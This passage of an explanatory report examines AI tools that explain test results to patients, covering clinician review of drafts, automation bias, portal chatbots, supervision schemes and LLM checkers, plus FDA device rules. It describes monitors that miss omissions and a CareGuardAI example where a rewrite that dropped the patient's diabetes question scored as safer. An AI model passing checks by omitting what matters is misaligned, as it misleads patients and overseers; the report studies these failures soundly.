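Sending every doubtful case to hospital would reduce the risk of under-triage, but it could also send many people who don't need to go. Suppose 1,000 patients ask about their results and 10 of them need urgent care. Software with the error rates that GPT-5.5 had in the *CARE-Bench* test would correctly escalate nine of the ten and wrongly escalate 163 of the other 990. About one in nineteen of the people it escalated would need urgent care. The false-alarm rate may be lower for ordinary blood tests, because the benchmark contains many ambiguous cases,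 but urgent results may also be rarer than one in a hundred.

The 163 face a frightening evening, and perhaps a large bill and hours in a waiting room. Unnecessary visits also crowd emergency departments, which delays care for people who are seriously ill. Hua and colleagues point to research on clinicians who learn to ignore alarms because so many are unimportant. Patients could learn to ignore warnings too. Someone who has gone to hospital twice because of a harmless result may stay at home the third time, when an abnormal potassium result is real. A test that counted only missed emergencies would reward software for raising false alarms, so any benchmark for escalation, including the one the FDA has proposed, needs to count both kinds of error.

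Hospitals can make false alarms less harmful by having a nurse phone the patient within the hour, an option the Mount Sinai scale lacked. The nurse can ask about symptoms, check the patient's medicines and earlier results, and arrange a repeat test for the same day. The software could refer uncertain cases to the nurse and reserve "go to the emergency department now" for results like the potassium of 6.4.

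## Stanford's drafts for doctors: what clinician review adds

Many of the errors described so far would do less harm if a clinician caught them before the patient read the explanation. Stanford Health Care in California uses an LLM to draft comments on patients' test results, which a physician then edits and sends. Most of the clinicians Stanford surveyed like the tool, but Stanford has not reported how many errors they catch. In a simulation elsewhere, doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors in AI drafts.

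### From result to message

Armitage (2025), in *AI tool assists doctors in sharing lab results*, describes how a Stanford patient gets an explanation:

1. A physician orders a test, such as blood work, an X-ray or a biopsy.
2. The result arrives in the electronic record, and the patient can usually open it right away.
3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drafts a comment in plain language.
4. The physician reads the draft, edits it if necessary and sends it, or ignores it and writes something else.

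Ten primary care physicians tried the tool for a month. Stanford adjusted it based on their feedback, and 24 physicians then used it for two more months. Christopher Sharp, Stanford Medicine's chief medical information officer, put the total slightly higher, at about 40 physicians, in CAP Today's *Stanford clinicians use AI to draft lab test result comments* (2025). About half of them used the tool consistently, while the rest wrote their own comments or sent none.

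By June 2025, about 300 primary care clinicians were using the tool. Stanford had also extended the trial to dermatology and gastroenterology, where many reports concern routine findings such as colon polyps. It had not yet tried the tool on the more complex pathology of cancer and blood diseases. Sharp stressed that clinicians alone are responsible for the accuracy of what they send, and that Stanford warns them about the kinds of errors to expect.

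### What the clinicians reported

*Clinician Perspectives on AI-Generated Drafts of Patient Test Result Explanations* (Shah, Nair and colleagues, JAMA Network Open, 2025) reports a survey of users during a wider rollout from January to March 2025. Of the 244 clinicians who used the tool at least once, 93 completed the survey.

| Survey answer | Share of the 93 |
|---|---|
| The tool is easy to use | 84.9% |
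| I expect to use it long term | 82.8% |
| It is useful for laboratory results | 72.0% |
| It improves the quality of explanations | 72.0% |
| It makes me more efficient | 71.0% |
| It is useful for imaging results | 63.4% |
| I use it frequently | 58.1% |
| It is ready for broad use | 53.8% |
| It motivates me to send comments more often | 41.9% |

Fifty clinicians considered the tool ready for broad use, which is 54% of those who answered but only 20% of all users. The 151 users who did not answer may have been less enthusiastic.

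The last row may matter most to patients, because without an AI draft they often get no comment. One clinician wrote that the drafts covered every result, including ones "which I often used to skip".

Others found the drafts incomplete or wrong. Thirteen of the 16 free-text comments about accuracy were negative, as were six of the 11 about completeness. One clinician complained that the tool left out some laboratory results and explained others incorrectly. Another disliked the phrase "this is common for your age", which could falsely reassure patients. These complaints show that clinicians caught errors, but they don't measure how many errors clinicians missed.

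The clinicians thought the tool saved them a median of 1.1 minutes per result, with individual estimates ranging from five minutes saved to 3.3 minutes lost. Such impressions can be wrong. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* describes an earlier Stanford pilot in which GPT-4 drafted replies to patients' questions. Clinicians used an average of 20% of the drafts and felt less burdened, but they spent as much time reading and writing as before, according to Physician's Weekly. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies that show a similar pattern. Clinicians made little use of the drafts in real pilots, edited nearly every draft and did not consistently save time.

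Shah and colleagues did not report how many drafts contained errors, how many drafts physicians sent unchanged or how many errors reached patients. They also did not ask patients for their views. They recommend that future studies measure clinicians' time, the number of messages and patients' perspectives. Those studies should also count the errors that reviewers miss.

### Epic's Art at Memorial Hermann

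Hospitals can now buy such a tool from Epic instead of building their own. It is part of Art, Epic's AI assistant for clinicians. Epic also sells a separate assistant that explains results to patients without prior review. Memorial Hermann, a health system in Houston, began piloting Art's result comments in December 2025. Memorial Hermann (2026) reports that its staff had written more than 55,000 messages with Art's help by September 2026.

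Clinicians who started with a draft saved an average of nine seconds per comment. Over 55,000 messages, that is about 138 hours across the health system. Nine seconds is far less than the 1.1 minutes that Stanford's clinicians thought they saved, though the tools and the clinicians were different. A small saving could be a good sign if clinicians type less and use that time to check the draft, but Memorial Hermann does not report how long they spend on each task.

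Checking may take especially long for test results. Xi (2026), in *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients*, describes a study in which physicians spent the most time per message on clinical interpretation. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 portal conversations. Its main warning is that AI errors can slow doctors down when they write to patients.

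Memorial Hermann also reports that patients sent 32% fewer follow-up messages about their results when the clinician had started with Art's draft. Clearer explanations may be the reason, but clinicians chose when to use a draft, and if they did so mostly for simple, normal results, those patients would have had fewer questions anyway. False reassurance would also reduce messages, because a patient who reads that an abnormal kidney value is normal has no reason to write back. The announcement includes no figures on errors. One Stanford clinician, by contrast, used the tool less because patients replied with more questions.

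### Twenty doctors and four wrong drafts

Biro and colleagues tested clinician review directly in a simulation published in npj Digital Medicine in 2025. They gave 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore–Washington area 18 typical portal messages with AI-drafted replies to review and edit. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors in four of the drafts:

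- a misspelled medicine
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- no recognition of urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a generic answer about stomach viruses for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis

On average, the 20 doctors missed two-thirds of the errors in these four drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. At least 13 missed each error, and only five noticed the ketoacidosis. One doctor corrected all four drafts, while seven to nine sent each draft unedited. Even so, 90% said afterward they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% considered the drafts safe to use.

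These figures also imply that many doctors edited a wrong draft without fixing the error. Twenty doctors each reviewed four wrong drafts, and they missed the error in about 53 of those 80 reviews. They sent only 28 to 36 of the wrong drafts unedited, so in the other 17 to 25 misses, a doctor changed something else and left the error in place.

A hospital can't treat edits as proof that someone checked the facts. It also can't tell from an unedited draft whether anyone checked it, because the draft may have been correct. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians left 14.9% of 960 AI-drafted visit notes unchanged, and the average share of words they changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% depending on the physician.

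The simulation was small. If 13 of 20 doctors miss an error, the true share could be from about 41% to 85%. The doctors also knew that no real patient was waiting for the answer, which may have made them less careful. Since all of them worked from drafts, the study can't show how many would have missed the ketoacidosis when writing their own reply. Still, the result is bad enough that a hospital shouldn't assume, without testing its own reviewers, that they do much better.

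### Why doctors may check good drafts less

The misses are partly due to automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

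Warnings and training may not be enough to prevent this. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites a randomized trial in which physicians' accuracy fell by 14 to 18 percentage points when an LLM gave them incorrect recommendations, even though they had received 20 hours of training in using AI. Stanford's warnings about typical errors are sensible but much weaker than that training.

The bias may grow as the drafts improve. Biro and colleagues suggested that the doctors in their study became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. Suppose a physician sends ten result comments each working day. If 5% of the drafts contain an error, the physician sees one every two days. At 0.5%, the physician sees about one a month, and skimming will seem reasonable after weeks of finding nothing wrong.

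The remaining errors may also be harder to spot. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* points out that a model can improve on average while its errors shift toward the cases that clinicians also get wrong. People defer to AI more when its output is hard to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) raises the concern that, over the longer term, clinicians may lose some of the skill they need to check the software.

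The claim that doctors' review gets worse as drafts improve is still mostly a prediction. Biro's team tested only one error rate, 4 in 18, so the simulation can't show how doctors would behave if errors were rare.

### How many errors would reach patients

The share of messages sent with an error is roughly the share of drafts that contain one multiplied by the share of those that reviewers miss. In a hypothetical example, if 500 of 10,000 drafts (5%) contain an error and clinicians miss 40% of them, they would fix 300 and send 200 with an error, which is 2% of all messages.

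Halving either number halves the result. The error rates in this table are illustrative, but three of the miss rates come from research on related tasks:

| Share of errors that reviewers miss | 10% of drafts wrong | 5% of drafts wrong | 1% of drafts wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% (speech-recognition notes) | 1.2% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 40% (the example above) | 4.0% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 50% (omissions, with the source alongside) | 5.0% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
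| Two-thirds (Biro's simulation) | 6.7% | 3.3% | 0.7% |

The most favorable rate comes from *For the record*, which reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Errors that common probably keep reviewers alert, so the figure may be too optimistic for drafts that are usually right. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites the study behind the 50% figure, in which clinicians with the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions.

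Automation bias can cancel out an improvement in the software. If the error rate in drafts falls from 5% to 2.5% but reviewers become careless and miss 80% of errors instead of 40%, the share of messages sent with an error stays at 2%. But if only 1% of drafts contain an error, no more than 1% of messages can contain an error from the draft, even if clinicians approve everything unread. A sufficiently accurate tool could therefore send out fewer errors without review than a mediocre tool does with review.

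The calculation treats all errors alike, which could hide a high miss rate for dangerous ones. Suppose that 4% of drafts contain a minor error and 1% a dangerous one, and that reviewers miss 30% of the minor errors but 80% of the dangerous ones, perhaps because these take more thought to recognize. The overall miss rate is still 40%, and 2% of messages still go out with an error, but 0.8% of all messages contain a dangerous one. The calculation also leaves out any mistakes that clinicians introduce while editing.

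### What else a reviewer adds

Besides catching errors, a reviewing physician may be able to explain why the patient had the test and what will happen next. A draft might correctly tell a patient that her hemoglobin is slightly low and list some possible causes. Her surgeon can add, "I expected this after your operation, and we'll repeat the test in four weeks." Even if the hospital gives the software her surgical notes, they may not include this plan yet.

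In *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, 30 clinicians in California explained why they changed AI drafts of their visit notes. Their reasons included missing clinical details, overconfident statements, the software's lack of information about the patient's situation, legal risk and billing requirements. Stanford's clinicians also asked for drafts that used more information from recent visit notes.

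Drafts can also alert physicians to medical problems. Stanford (2026) describes a different tool, which summarizes hospital stays, that alerted a doctor to a patient's anemia when the doctor hadn't been fully aware of it. A fair comparison would therefore count the errors that drafts help physicians avoid as well as the errors in drafts that physicians fail to catch.

Review also gives the patient a named person who has seen the result and can answer questions, order another test or correct a mistake. Some rules on disclosing AI use depend on whether a clinician reviewed the message.

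But a physician who is responsible for a draft can still miss its errors. If a hospital expects physicians to approve drafts in a few seconds, it makes mistakes likely and leaves the physicians to take the blame. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* describes the law as unsettled on how to divide responsibility for harm from AI-assisted diagnosis.

### Making errors easier to see

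A hospital can help reviewers by showing the source value beside each statement in the draft. In this invented example, the second row exposes a severity error that a physician reading only the draft could easily miss:

| Statement in the draft | Source result | Laboratory's normal range |
|---|---|---|
| "Your blood sugar is normal." | Fasting glucose 92 mg/dL | 70–99 |
| "Your kidneys are working normally." | Estimated kidney filtration rate 52 | 60 or above |
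| *Not mentioned in the draft* | Potassium 5.6 mmol/L | 3.5–5.0 |

The last row is included because the draft doesn't mention the potassium result, so a display based only on the draft's statements would omit it. For a blood panel, ordinary software can find such omissions by listing every abnormal value that the draft doesn't mention. This is harder for the free text of a scan report.

The display should show the test result rather than the AI's reasons for its wording. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, giving people an AI system's reasons doesn't reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increases their trust in wrong recommendations.

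A second LLM could check the draft before the physician sees it. The University of Wisconsin and UW Health released a free tool that grades AI summaries of patients' records, according to WisBusiness' *UW researchers build AI 'judge' to grade AI-written patient summaries* (2026). Hospitals should test any such checker separately on omissions. Fox and colleagues tested whether eight checker designs would score a flawed clinical note below a correct version, where guessing gives 0.5. The designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 when content had been added or altered, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when something was missing.

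Detection improved when the software first listed the facts in the source and then looked for each one in the note. The better of two such methods still found only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, and it wrongly flagged 6.2% of the correct ones. It could help a physician check the draft, but it can't replace the physician's check.

Hospitals could also ask physicians to interpret the result themselves before they see the draft. This would probably weaken the draft's influence, but it takes time, and Memorial Hermann's average saving was only nine seconds. A hospital could reserve the extra step for abnormal or unusual results.

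Whatever design a hospital chooses, it needs to measure whether its reviewers catch errors. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for testing AI in drug development, treats human review as a safeguard that itself needs testing. A hospital could test its reviewers by occasionally inserting a known error into a draft and holding the message back if the physician approves it. If reviewers missed 80 of 200 such errors, their estimated miss rate for errors of that kind would be 40%, give or take about seven percentage points.

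## Quest AI Companion and Epic's Emmie: explanations inside patient portals

In 2026, Quest, Epic and Oracle put chatbots inside the portals where patients read their official results. Patients no longer have to paste their results into ChatGPT, because the chatbots can already access them, and often their medical history. But unlike Stanford's drafts, the answers go straight to the patient, and none of the three companies appears to have published figures on the answers' accuracy.

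### Quest AI Companion

Quest launched AI Companion on March 2, 2026, for every adult who uses MyQuest, its free portal and app. The tool runs on Google's Gemini models. Patients can ask what a test is for, whether a value is high, how it has changed and what to ask their doctor.

Quest Diagnostics (2026) advertises that Quest AI Companion analyzes up to five years of results, but the tool reads no more than the last 20 completed results, according to the company's *Want a clearer understanding of your lab results*. If each round of testing counts as one result, someone tested every three months gets the full five years, but someone tested monthly gets only 20 months. Patients who are tested more often because they are sicker may therefore get a shorter history.

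The tool also receives the patient's age and sex, but no medications, diagnoses, procedures or results from other laboratories. For the 68-year-old woman with low hemoglobin in the earlier example, the tool's data could include the fall from 13.9 to 11.4 if Quest had done both tests, but not her use of naproxen, which makes bleeding more likely.

Quest states that the tool "cannot provide a diagnosis or recommend treatment", yet it promotes the tool in its launch announcement as a way to "uncover potential health risks". The distinction between a risk and a diagnosis may matter in law, but a patient who learns that three rising glucose values may indicate a risk of diabetes will probably take that as close to a diagnosis.

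Quest doesn't describe any clinician review of the answers, before or after patients read them. Patients can copy an answer to show their doctor, but they can't reopen a chat after closing it. Quest may use transcripts and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings to improve the tool, so its staff could find errors that way. The ratings are a weak safety check, though, because a patient who has been falsely reassured may well press thumbs-up.

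Quest says it tested the chatbot but doesn't report what it found or explain what the chatbot does with a critical result. As a laboratory, Quest already has to alert clinicians to critical results. It could use the same list of critical values to trigger fixed, approved wording for patients, but nothing public shows whether it does.

### Emmie and Oracle's portal

Epic announced Emmie in August 2025 as an assistant for its patient portal, MyChart, to help with tasks such as appointments and bills. A conversational version, Ask Emmie, followed at the 2026 conference of HIMSS, a health-technology association, according to TechTarget's *Epic's Ask Emmie offers EHR-backed AI chatbot option for patients*. Ask Emmie also answers questions about symptoms and general health. Epic says Emmie can use visit notes, laboratory results and past messages, and can ask the patient follow-up questions.

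One adopter is Reid Health, a rural health system in eastern Indiana and western Ohio. Its chief information officer, Muhammad Siddiqui, says in a customer story from Epic that Emmie has access to the test results "from the last 12 months", but the same page refers to the patient's "entire health history". The difference matters because a hemoglobin value from 13 months ago may be the one that reveals a decline. Memorial Health in Savannah, Georgia, has been more cautious about Epic's AI in general. Diaz (2026), in *Memorial Health holds off on 50 Epic AI features*, reports that the health system plans to deploy it gradually, with clinical oversight.

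In the version Epic released in spring 2026, the care team can't see patients' chats with Emmie. Trevor Berceau, a research and development director at Epic, told TechTarget that the company was trying to balance openness with privacy, since some patients use chatbots to ask about embarrassing symptoms. That is a good reason, but without access to the chats, a clinician can't correct a wrong answer unless the patient mentions it.

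Berceau also said that access to the chart makes "a pretty big difference" to accuracy and safety. Epic has not published the data behind this claim. Emmie has since gained new sources of information. In *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*, Landi (2026) reported in October that outside developers can now connect their apps to Emmie. Testing Emmie without those apps would give only partial evidence of how it performs with them.

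Unlike a general chatbot, Emmie can put patients in the queue for a video visit, for example when a father asks about his son's pink eye. This could help a patient with an urgent result if the software identifies it as urgent. Epic has not described how Emmie handles critical results or whether it alerts anyone.

Oracle, which also sells electronic record systems to hospitals, released its AI portal across the US on August 12, 2026. Oracle (2026) promises plain-language answers based on the patient's record, with citations to sources and a visual bar marking AI-written text. The citations can help a careful reader spot fabricated claims, but not information that the answer left out.

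Oracle bars the software from giving diagnoses, medical advice or treatment recommendations. The software tells patients who ask for advice to consult their provider, or to call 911 or go to an emergency room if they believe they are having an emergency. Patients must therefore judge for themselves whether they are having an emergency, which can be hard because someone with a potassium of 6.4 may feel well and see no emergency.

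| | Quest AI Companion | Ask Emmie | Oracle's portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it reads | Up to 20 Quest results from the past five years, age and sex | Visit notes, results and messages | The patient's Oracle record |
| Clinician sees answers first | No such review described | No | No such review described |
| Clinician sees answers afterward | Only if the patient shares them, as far as Quest has said | Only if the patient shares them | Nothing public |
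| Process for critical results | Nothing public | Nothing public, though it can arrange a video visit | Only general advice about emergencies |
| Accuracy figures | None public | None public | None public |

### A fuller record and a trusted name

Patients using a general chatbot have to know which facts matter and supply them. A portal tool can look up last year's value, the laboratory's reference range and perhaps the reason for the test. This should prevent many errors, though a record can also mislead, for example by listing a medicine the patient has stopped taking.

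Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025) note in *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* that one in five patients admitted to hospital has a record about as long as *Moby Dick*. LLMs can overlook details in the middle of such long texts, so the software may not use a finding even when it has access to it.

The portal's name affects how patients treat the answer. Quest's chief medical officer, Yuri Fesko, promoted AI Companion as coming from a provider people "already know and trust". This may be an effective appeal. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, cite research suggesting that patients' trust in medical AI comes from their relationships with human clinicians. But a patient who trusts an answer more has less reason to check it. In this invented example, the portal tool makes half as many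 falsely reassuring errors as the chatbot:

| Invented example | Falsely reassuring answers | Patients who act on them without checking | Misled patients per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbot | 2% | 50% | 100 |
| Portal tool | 1% | 90% | 90 |

Trust has almost canceled out the gain in accuracy. But it also makes patients more likely to go to hospital when the portal correctly advises it, a benefit the table leaves out. Nobody seems to have measured how much less often patients check a portal's answers than a chatbot's, so we don't know whether trust helps or harms them overall. I think a tool that carries a hospital's name should need better evidence before release, because patients will reasonably assume that someone has tested it.

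### A physician watching every chat

If a clinician had to approve every message, patients would lose the immediate answers that make these tools attractive. Researchers and companies have tried several other ways to supervise AI that talks to patients, mostly for tasks other than explaining results.

The most intensive form of oversight is live monitoring. Brodeur's team used it when testing AMIE, Google's AI system for medical conversations, at a primary care clinic in Boston between April and November 2025. AMIE asked 100 patients about their symptoms up to five days before an urgent care appointment, then presented possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. The analysis covers the 98 patients who kept the appointment.

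A physician watched each chat through screen sharing and had instructions to stop it for any of four reasons:

- an immediate risk of harm to the patient or someone else
- serious distress caused by the chat
- potential for clinical harm
- a request from the patient to stop

The physician spoke with the patient immediately afterward and corrected any errors, but the patient could still read a wrong answer first.

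The physicians stopped none of the chats but stepped in with remarks three times. One physician asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. The count of zero stopped chats therefore doesn't reflect the two remarks about urgency.

By the rule of three, no stops in 100 chats is compatible with a true stop rate of up to 3%. The team replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash after 50 encounters because of delays, so each model handled only about 50 chats, and the upper limit for each is about 6%. Clinic staff had already excluded patients who needed emergency care, and the patients knew that a physician was watching.

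AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its first suggestion was right in 56%. Physicians who didn't know who had written each treatment plan rated AMIE's plans about as safe and appropriate as those of the clinic's own doctors, but less practical and cost-effective.

Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of supervision is resource-intensive. A physician with time to watch a whole chat about a test result could often just explain the result, so live monitoring is better suited to early trials than to routine use. A hospital also can't count on the next appointment to catch what the supervisor missed. In 16 of the 60 surveys they completed, the clinic's doctors said they had no chance to read the chat or its summary before the appointment.

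### A rating within 15 minutes

Alan, a French health and insurance company, has a chatbot called Mo in its medical advice service. Mo answers patients immediately, and a general practitioner must then rate each message within 15 minutes. If the doctor hides a message, they take over the conversation. At the end, the doctor reviews the whole exchange and contacts the patient.

*Conversational Medical AI* (Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues, 2024) reports on three weeks of use in autumn 2024. Alan randomly offered Mo to about half of the patients with suitable questions, and 298 patients completed a conversation with it. Of Mo's 1,265 messages, the doctors rated 45 as poor and hid three. They found potentially dangerous inaccuracies in one conversation but considered no conversation dangerous overall. With one such conversation in 298, the true rate of these inaccuracies could plausibly be as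 high as about 1.9%.

Patients in conversations that involved Mo typically replied in about a minute, so many had probably read and answered a message before a doctor rated it. But most people who receive a falsely reassuring explanation of a blood test won't do anything irreversible within 15 minutes. The main danger is that they close the app and never see the correction. Alan's doctors can contact patients directly in urgent cases, and a portal would need the same option.

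Patients who used Mo rated their conversations slightly clearer than patients who dealt only with doctors did (3.73 out of 4, compared with 3.62), and trusted the information about equally. However, only 20% of patients gave ratings, and Alan funded the study and employed most of its authors. The study excluded conversations with attached documents or pictures, so it provides little evidence about explaining test reports.

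Alan's assistant, Mo, operated from 9 am to 11 pm, when doctors were available to supervise it, while Quest's tool answers around the clock. A hospital that required the same supervision as Alan would have to pay for overnight reviewers or switch off the explanations at a time when many patients want them.

### Loosening supervision in stages

Alan also introduced Mo in stages, first to its own employees, then to a small share of members and finally to half of all members. Each stage lasted until Mo met safety and stability targets. Doctors rated every message throughout.

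A hospital could also loosen the supervision itself. A hypothetical plan for a tool that explains test results might have three stages:

1. A physician approves every explanation for the first 100 patients.
2. A physician reviews the explanations afterward, up to the 500th patient.
3. A physician checks a weekly sample.

Such a plan is attractive because the system has to build up a record before it gets more freedom, but the record is still short. If the physician found no dangerous errors in the first 100 explanations, the true rate could be as high as 3%. If there were none in the first 500, it could be as high as 0.6%. Both limits assume that the physician notices every dangerous error, which the simulation with 20 primary care doctors suggests is optimistic.

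The limits also apply only to the kinds of results the system has already explained. A system could explain 500 cholesterol values correctly and still fail on its first biopsy report. The hospital should therefore run the stages separately for each type of result and start again after a major change to the model. It should also decide in advance which errors would send the system back to an earlier stage.

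The size of the weekly sample affects how quickly the hospital would notice a new fault. Suppose it sends 10,000 explanations a week and checks 200 at random. If 0.2% contain a serious error, the sample has a 33% chance of including at least one. If a faulty update raises the rate to 1%, that chance rises to 87%, so the hospital would probably notice within a week. By then, about 100 patients would have received an explanation with a serious error. Checking more of the abnormal results and fewer of the normal ones would make the same 200 reviews more useful.

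### A second model as the checker

Software can check every explanation, including those sent at night. The University of Wisconsin's free grading tool uses an LLM to score AI-written summaries on nine items, including accuracy, completeness, organization and usefulness to the clinician. It flags poor summaries but doesn't correct them. UW Health already uses the tool to monitor summaries and AI-drafted notes, according to WisBusiness.

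Croxford and colleagues tested the method on 40 summaries. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, scored 0.818 for agreement with seven physicians, where 1 is perfect agreement. That figure compares the median score from seven runs of the model with the physicians' median score, so a hospital that ran the model only once might get less reliable grades. One evaluation took 22 seconds and cost about five cents. Seven would take about two and a half minutes, compared with around ten minutes for a physician to do one.

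Agreement with the physicians fell to 0.768 when several AI models discussed a summary and settled on a score together, instead of one model scoring it alone. In one example, the physicians and the single model both gave a summary 3 out of 5 for organization, but the group gave it 5 because the models quickly agreed with each other's praise.

The tool grades summaries of medical records for clinicians. Its scorecard doesn't cover whether an explanation's tone fits the seriousness of the result or whether it tells the patient how soon to act, so a portal would need a different scorecard. Liao and Chen (2026), who worked on the Wisconsin study, warn in teaching slides about three further problems: data that differ from those used in testing, developers who optimize for the score, and bias in the judge.

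CareGuardAI, a research system from Virginia Tech and the University of Texas at Arlington, checks answers before patients see them. Nasarian, Neog and colleagues (2026), in *CareGuardAI*, describe the process:

1. A small model classifies the patient's question by risk and may ask about missing facts, such as pregnancy or how severe the symptoms are.
2. GPT-4o-mini writes an answer under restrictions that depend on the risk.
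3. Two checkers score the answer from 1 to 5, one for clinical risk and one for fabrication.
4. The system releases the answer if both scores are 2 or lower. Otherwise, it rewrites the answer up to three times, then blocks it if it still fails.

The process takes about 14 seconds on average. In three benchmarks, between 98.7% and 99.8% of answers passed both checks, compared with 60% to 87% for GPT-4o-mini alone. But these figures depend on the system's own checkers. In a separate test with 200 questions, the fabrication checker scored 77% on a measure where guessing gives 50%, which means it would rank a true answer above a fabricated one roughly three times out of four. It was weaker on subtle fabrications, such as the "small" effusion in the NYU study. The team tested the system without patient records or clinicians, and acknowledges that the system may send people with minor questions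 to a doctor unnecessarily.

### One omission in a good average

An average score can hide a single serious error, as two invented explanations of the echocardiogram report from the first section show. That report included a new pericardial effusion. Both explanations are scored on the eight Wisconsin scorecard items that use a five-point scale.

| Item | Explanation A: fluent, but omits the effusion | Explanation B: complete, but clumsy |
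|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5 | 5 |
| Thorough | 2 | 5 |
| Each of the other six items | 5 | 4 |
| Average | 4.6 | 4.3 |

Averaging gives the dangerous explanation the higher score. The Wisconsin tool scores each item separately, so a hospital can prevent this by setting a minimum score for thoroughness. CareGuardAI also avoids averaging by requiring an answer to pass both checks.

An average across many texts can also hide a few serious errors. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) reports on summaries of 100 emergency visits by older GPT models. The errors had an average harm score of 0.57 out of 7, but three scored at least 4, which meant "potential for permanent harm". GPT-4 left out relevant clinical information in 47% of its summaries.

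How much an omission matters also depends on the patient. *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of bleomycin, a cancer drug that can leave the lungs sensitive to high levels of oxygen for life. A drug taken years ago is a minor detail in most summaries, but leaving bleomycin out of one written before an operation could kill the patient, because anesthetists routinely give extra oxygen.

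Clegg's team proposes giving serious errors more weight and calling in a human when several AI judges disagree. Neither measure helps if all the judges miss an omission, because the error is never weighted and no human is called in. This could happen often, since the eight checker designs that Fox and colleagues tested were little better than guessing at detecting missing content.

A checker can give a better score to an answer that omits something important. In one of CareGuardAI's published examples, a patient who is always thirsty suspects diabetes. The first answer said that the patient most likely had type 2 diabetes and should start checking their blood sugar. It received a risk score of 4. The rewritten answer attributed the thirst to "dehydration or other conditions" and recommended seeing a professional. It scored 2, and the system released it. The first answer was overconfident,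 but the second didn't mention diabetes, which the patient had asked about and which was a good reason to get a blood test soon.

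## The FDA's 2026 papers: which tools are medical devices and what evidence they might need

Quest, Epic and Oracle have published no accuracy figures for their portal chatbots, and US law may not require them to produce any. That depends largely on whether the maker's intended use for the software makes it a medical device. Software for diagnosis or treatment can be a device even without hardware, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can then require evidence before the software goes on sale.

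In January 2026, the FDA issued guidance on how it interprets current law. In August, it published a paper asking the public how it should evaluate medical devices that use generative AI, which is software that creates new text or images.

### Four criteria for exempt software

The 21st Century Cures Act, the law behind the immediate release of test results, also removed some software from the definition of a medical device. One exemption covers clinical decision support, which helps a clinician decide about a patient's care. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on January 6 and reissued on January 29, explains the four criteria. The software must meet all of them:

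1. It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a laboratory instrument or a sensor.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It lets that professional review the basis for the recommendations, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

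Patient-facing tools fail the third criterion. According to the FDA, software that supports or gives recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. The fourth criterion suggests that Congress excluded these tools because most patients, unlike doctors, can't compare a recommendation with the guidelines and overrule it. Even software for professionals fails the fourth criterion if the decision is urgent, because the user is unlikely to have time to check the recommendation and automation bias grows under time pressure.

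This reasoning depends on professionals checking, but in the simulation doctors missed two-thirds of the errors in AI drafts, which suggests that they often don't. For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the software show users information such as its sources, its limits and any missing data. It doesn't recommend measuring how many errors users catch.

The legal status of the same text can therefore depend on who reads it first. One of the FDA's examples is software that turns a radiologist's findings into a proposed summary with a diagnostic recommendation, which a professional then revises and finalizes. The agency does not intend to enforce device rules against such software if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Stanford's drafts are similar in that a physician edits them. If a hospital sent the same summary and recommendation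 straight to the patient, this policy would not cover the software.

In a March presentation, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, FDA staff members Faruq and Deoras (2026) said that a calculator telling people with diabetes how much insulin to take before a meal is a device. The calculator fails the third criterion because its user is a patient, and the fourth because the decision is urgent.

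Law firms disagreed about how much the guidance had changed. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) described a more hands-off approach that lets more products skip FDA review, while Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) found no fundamental deregulatory shift. The FDA's leniency toward software that offers a single recommendation applies only to tools for professionals, not to chatbots that explain results to patients.

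### When test results become a pattern

The first criterion concerns how raw the data are. The FDA treats a single meaningful result as medical information, but it treats repeated sensor measurements as a pattern.

| Medical information | Image, signal or pattern |
|---|---|
| A glucose result from a laboratory | Readings from a continuous glucose monitor |
| A potassium level of 4.0 mmol/L in the patient's record | The instrument's electrical response, from which software calculates the potassium level |
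| A radiologist's written report | The scan itself |
| An ECG report in which a clinician has noted an abnormal rhythm | The ECG waveform |

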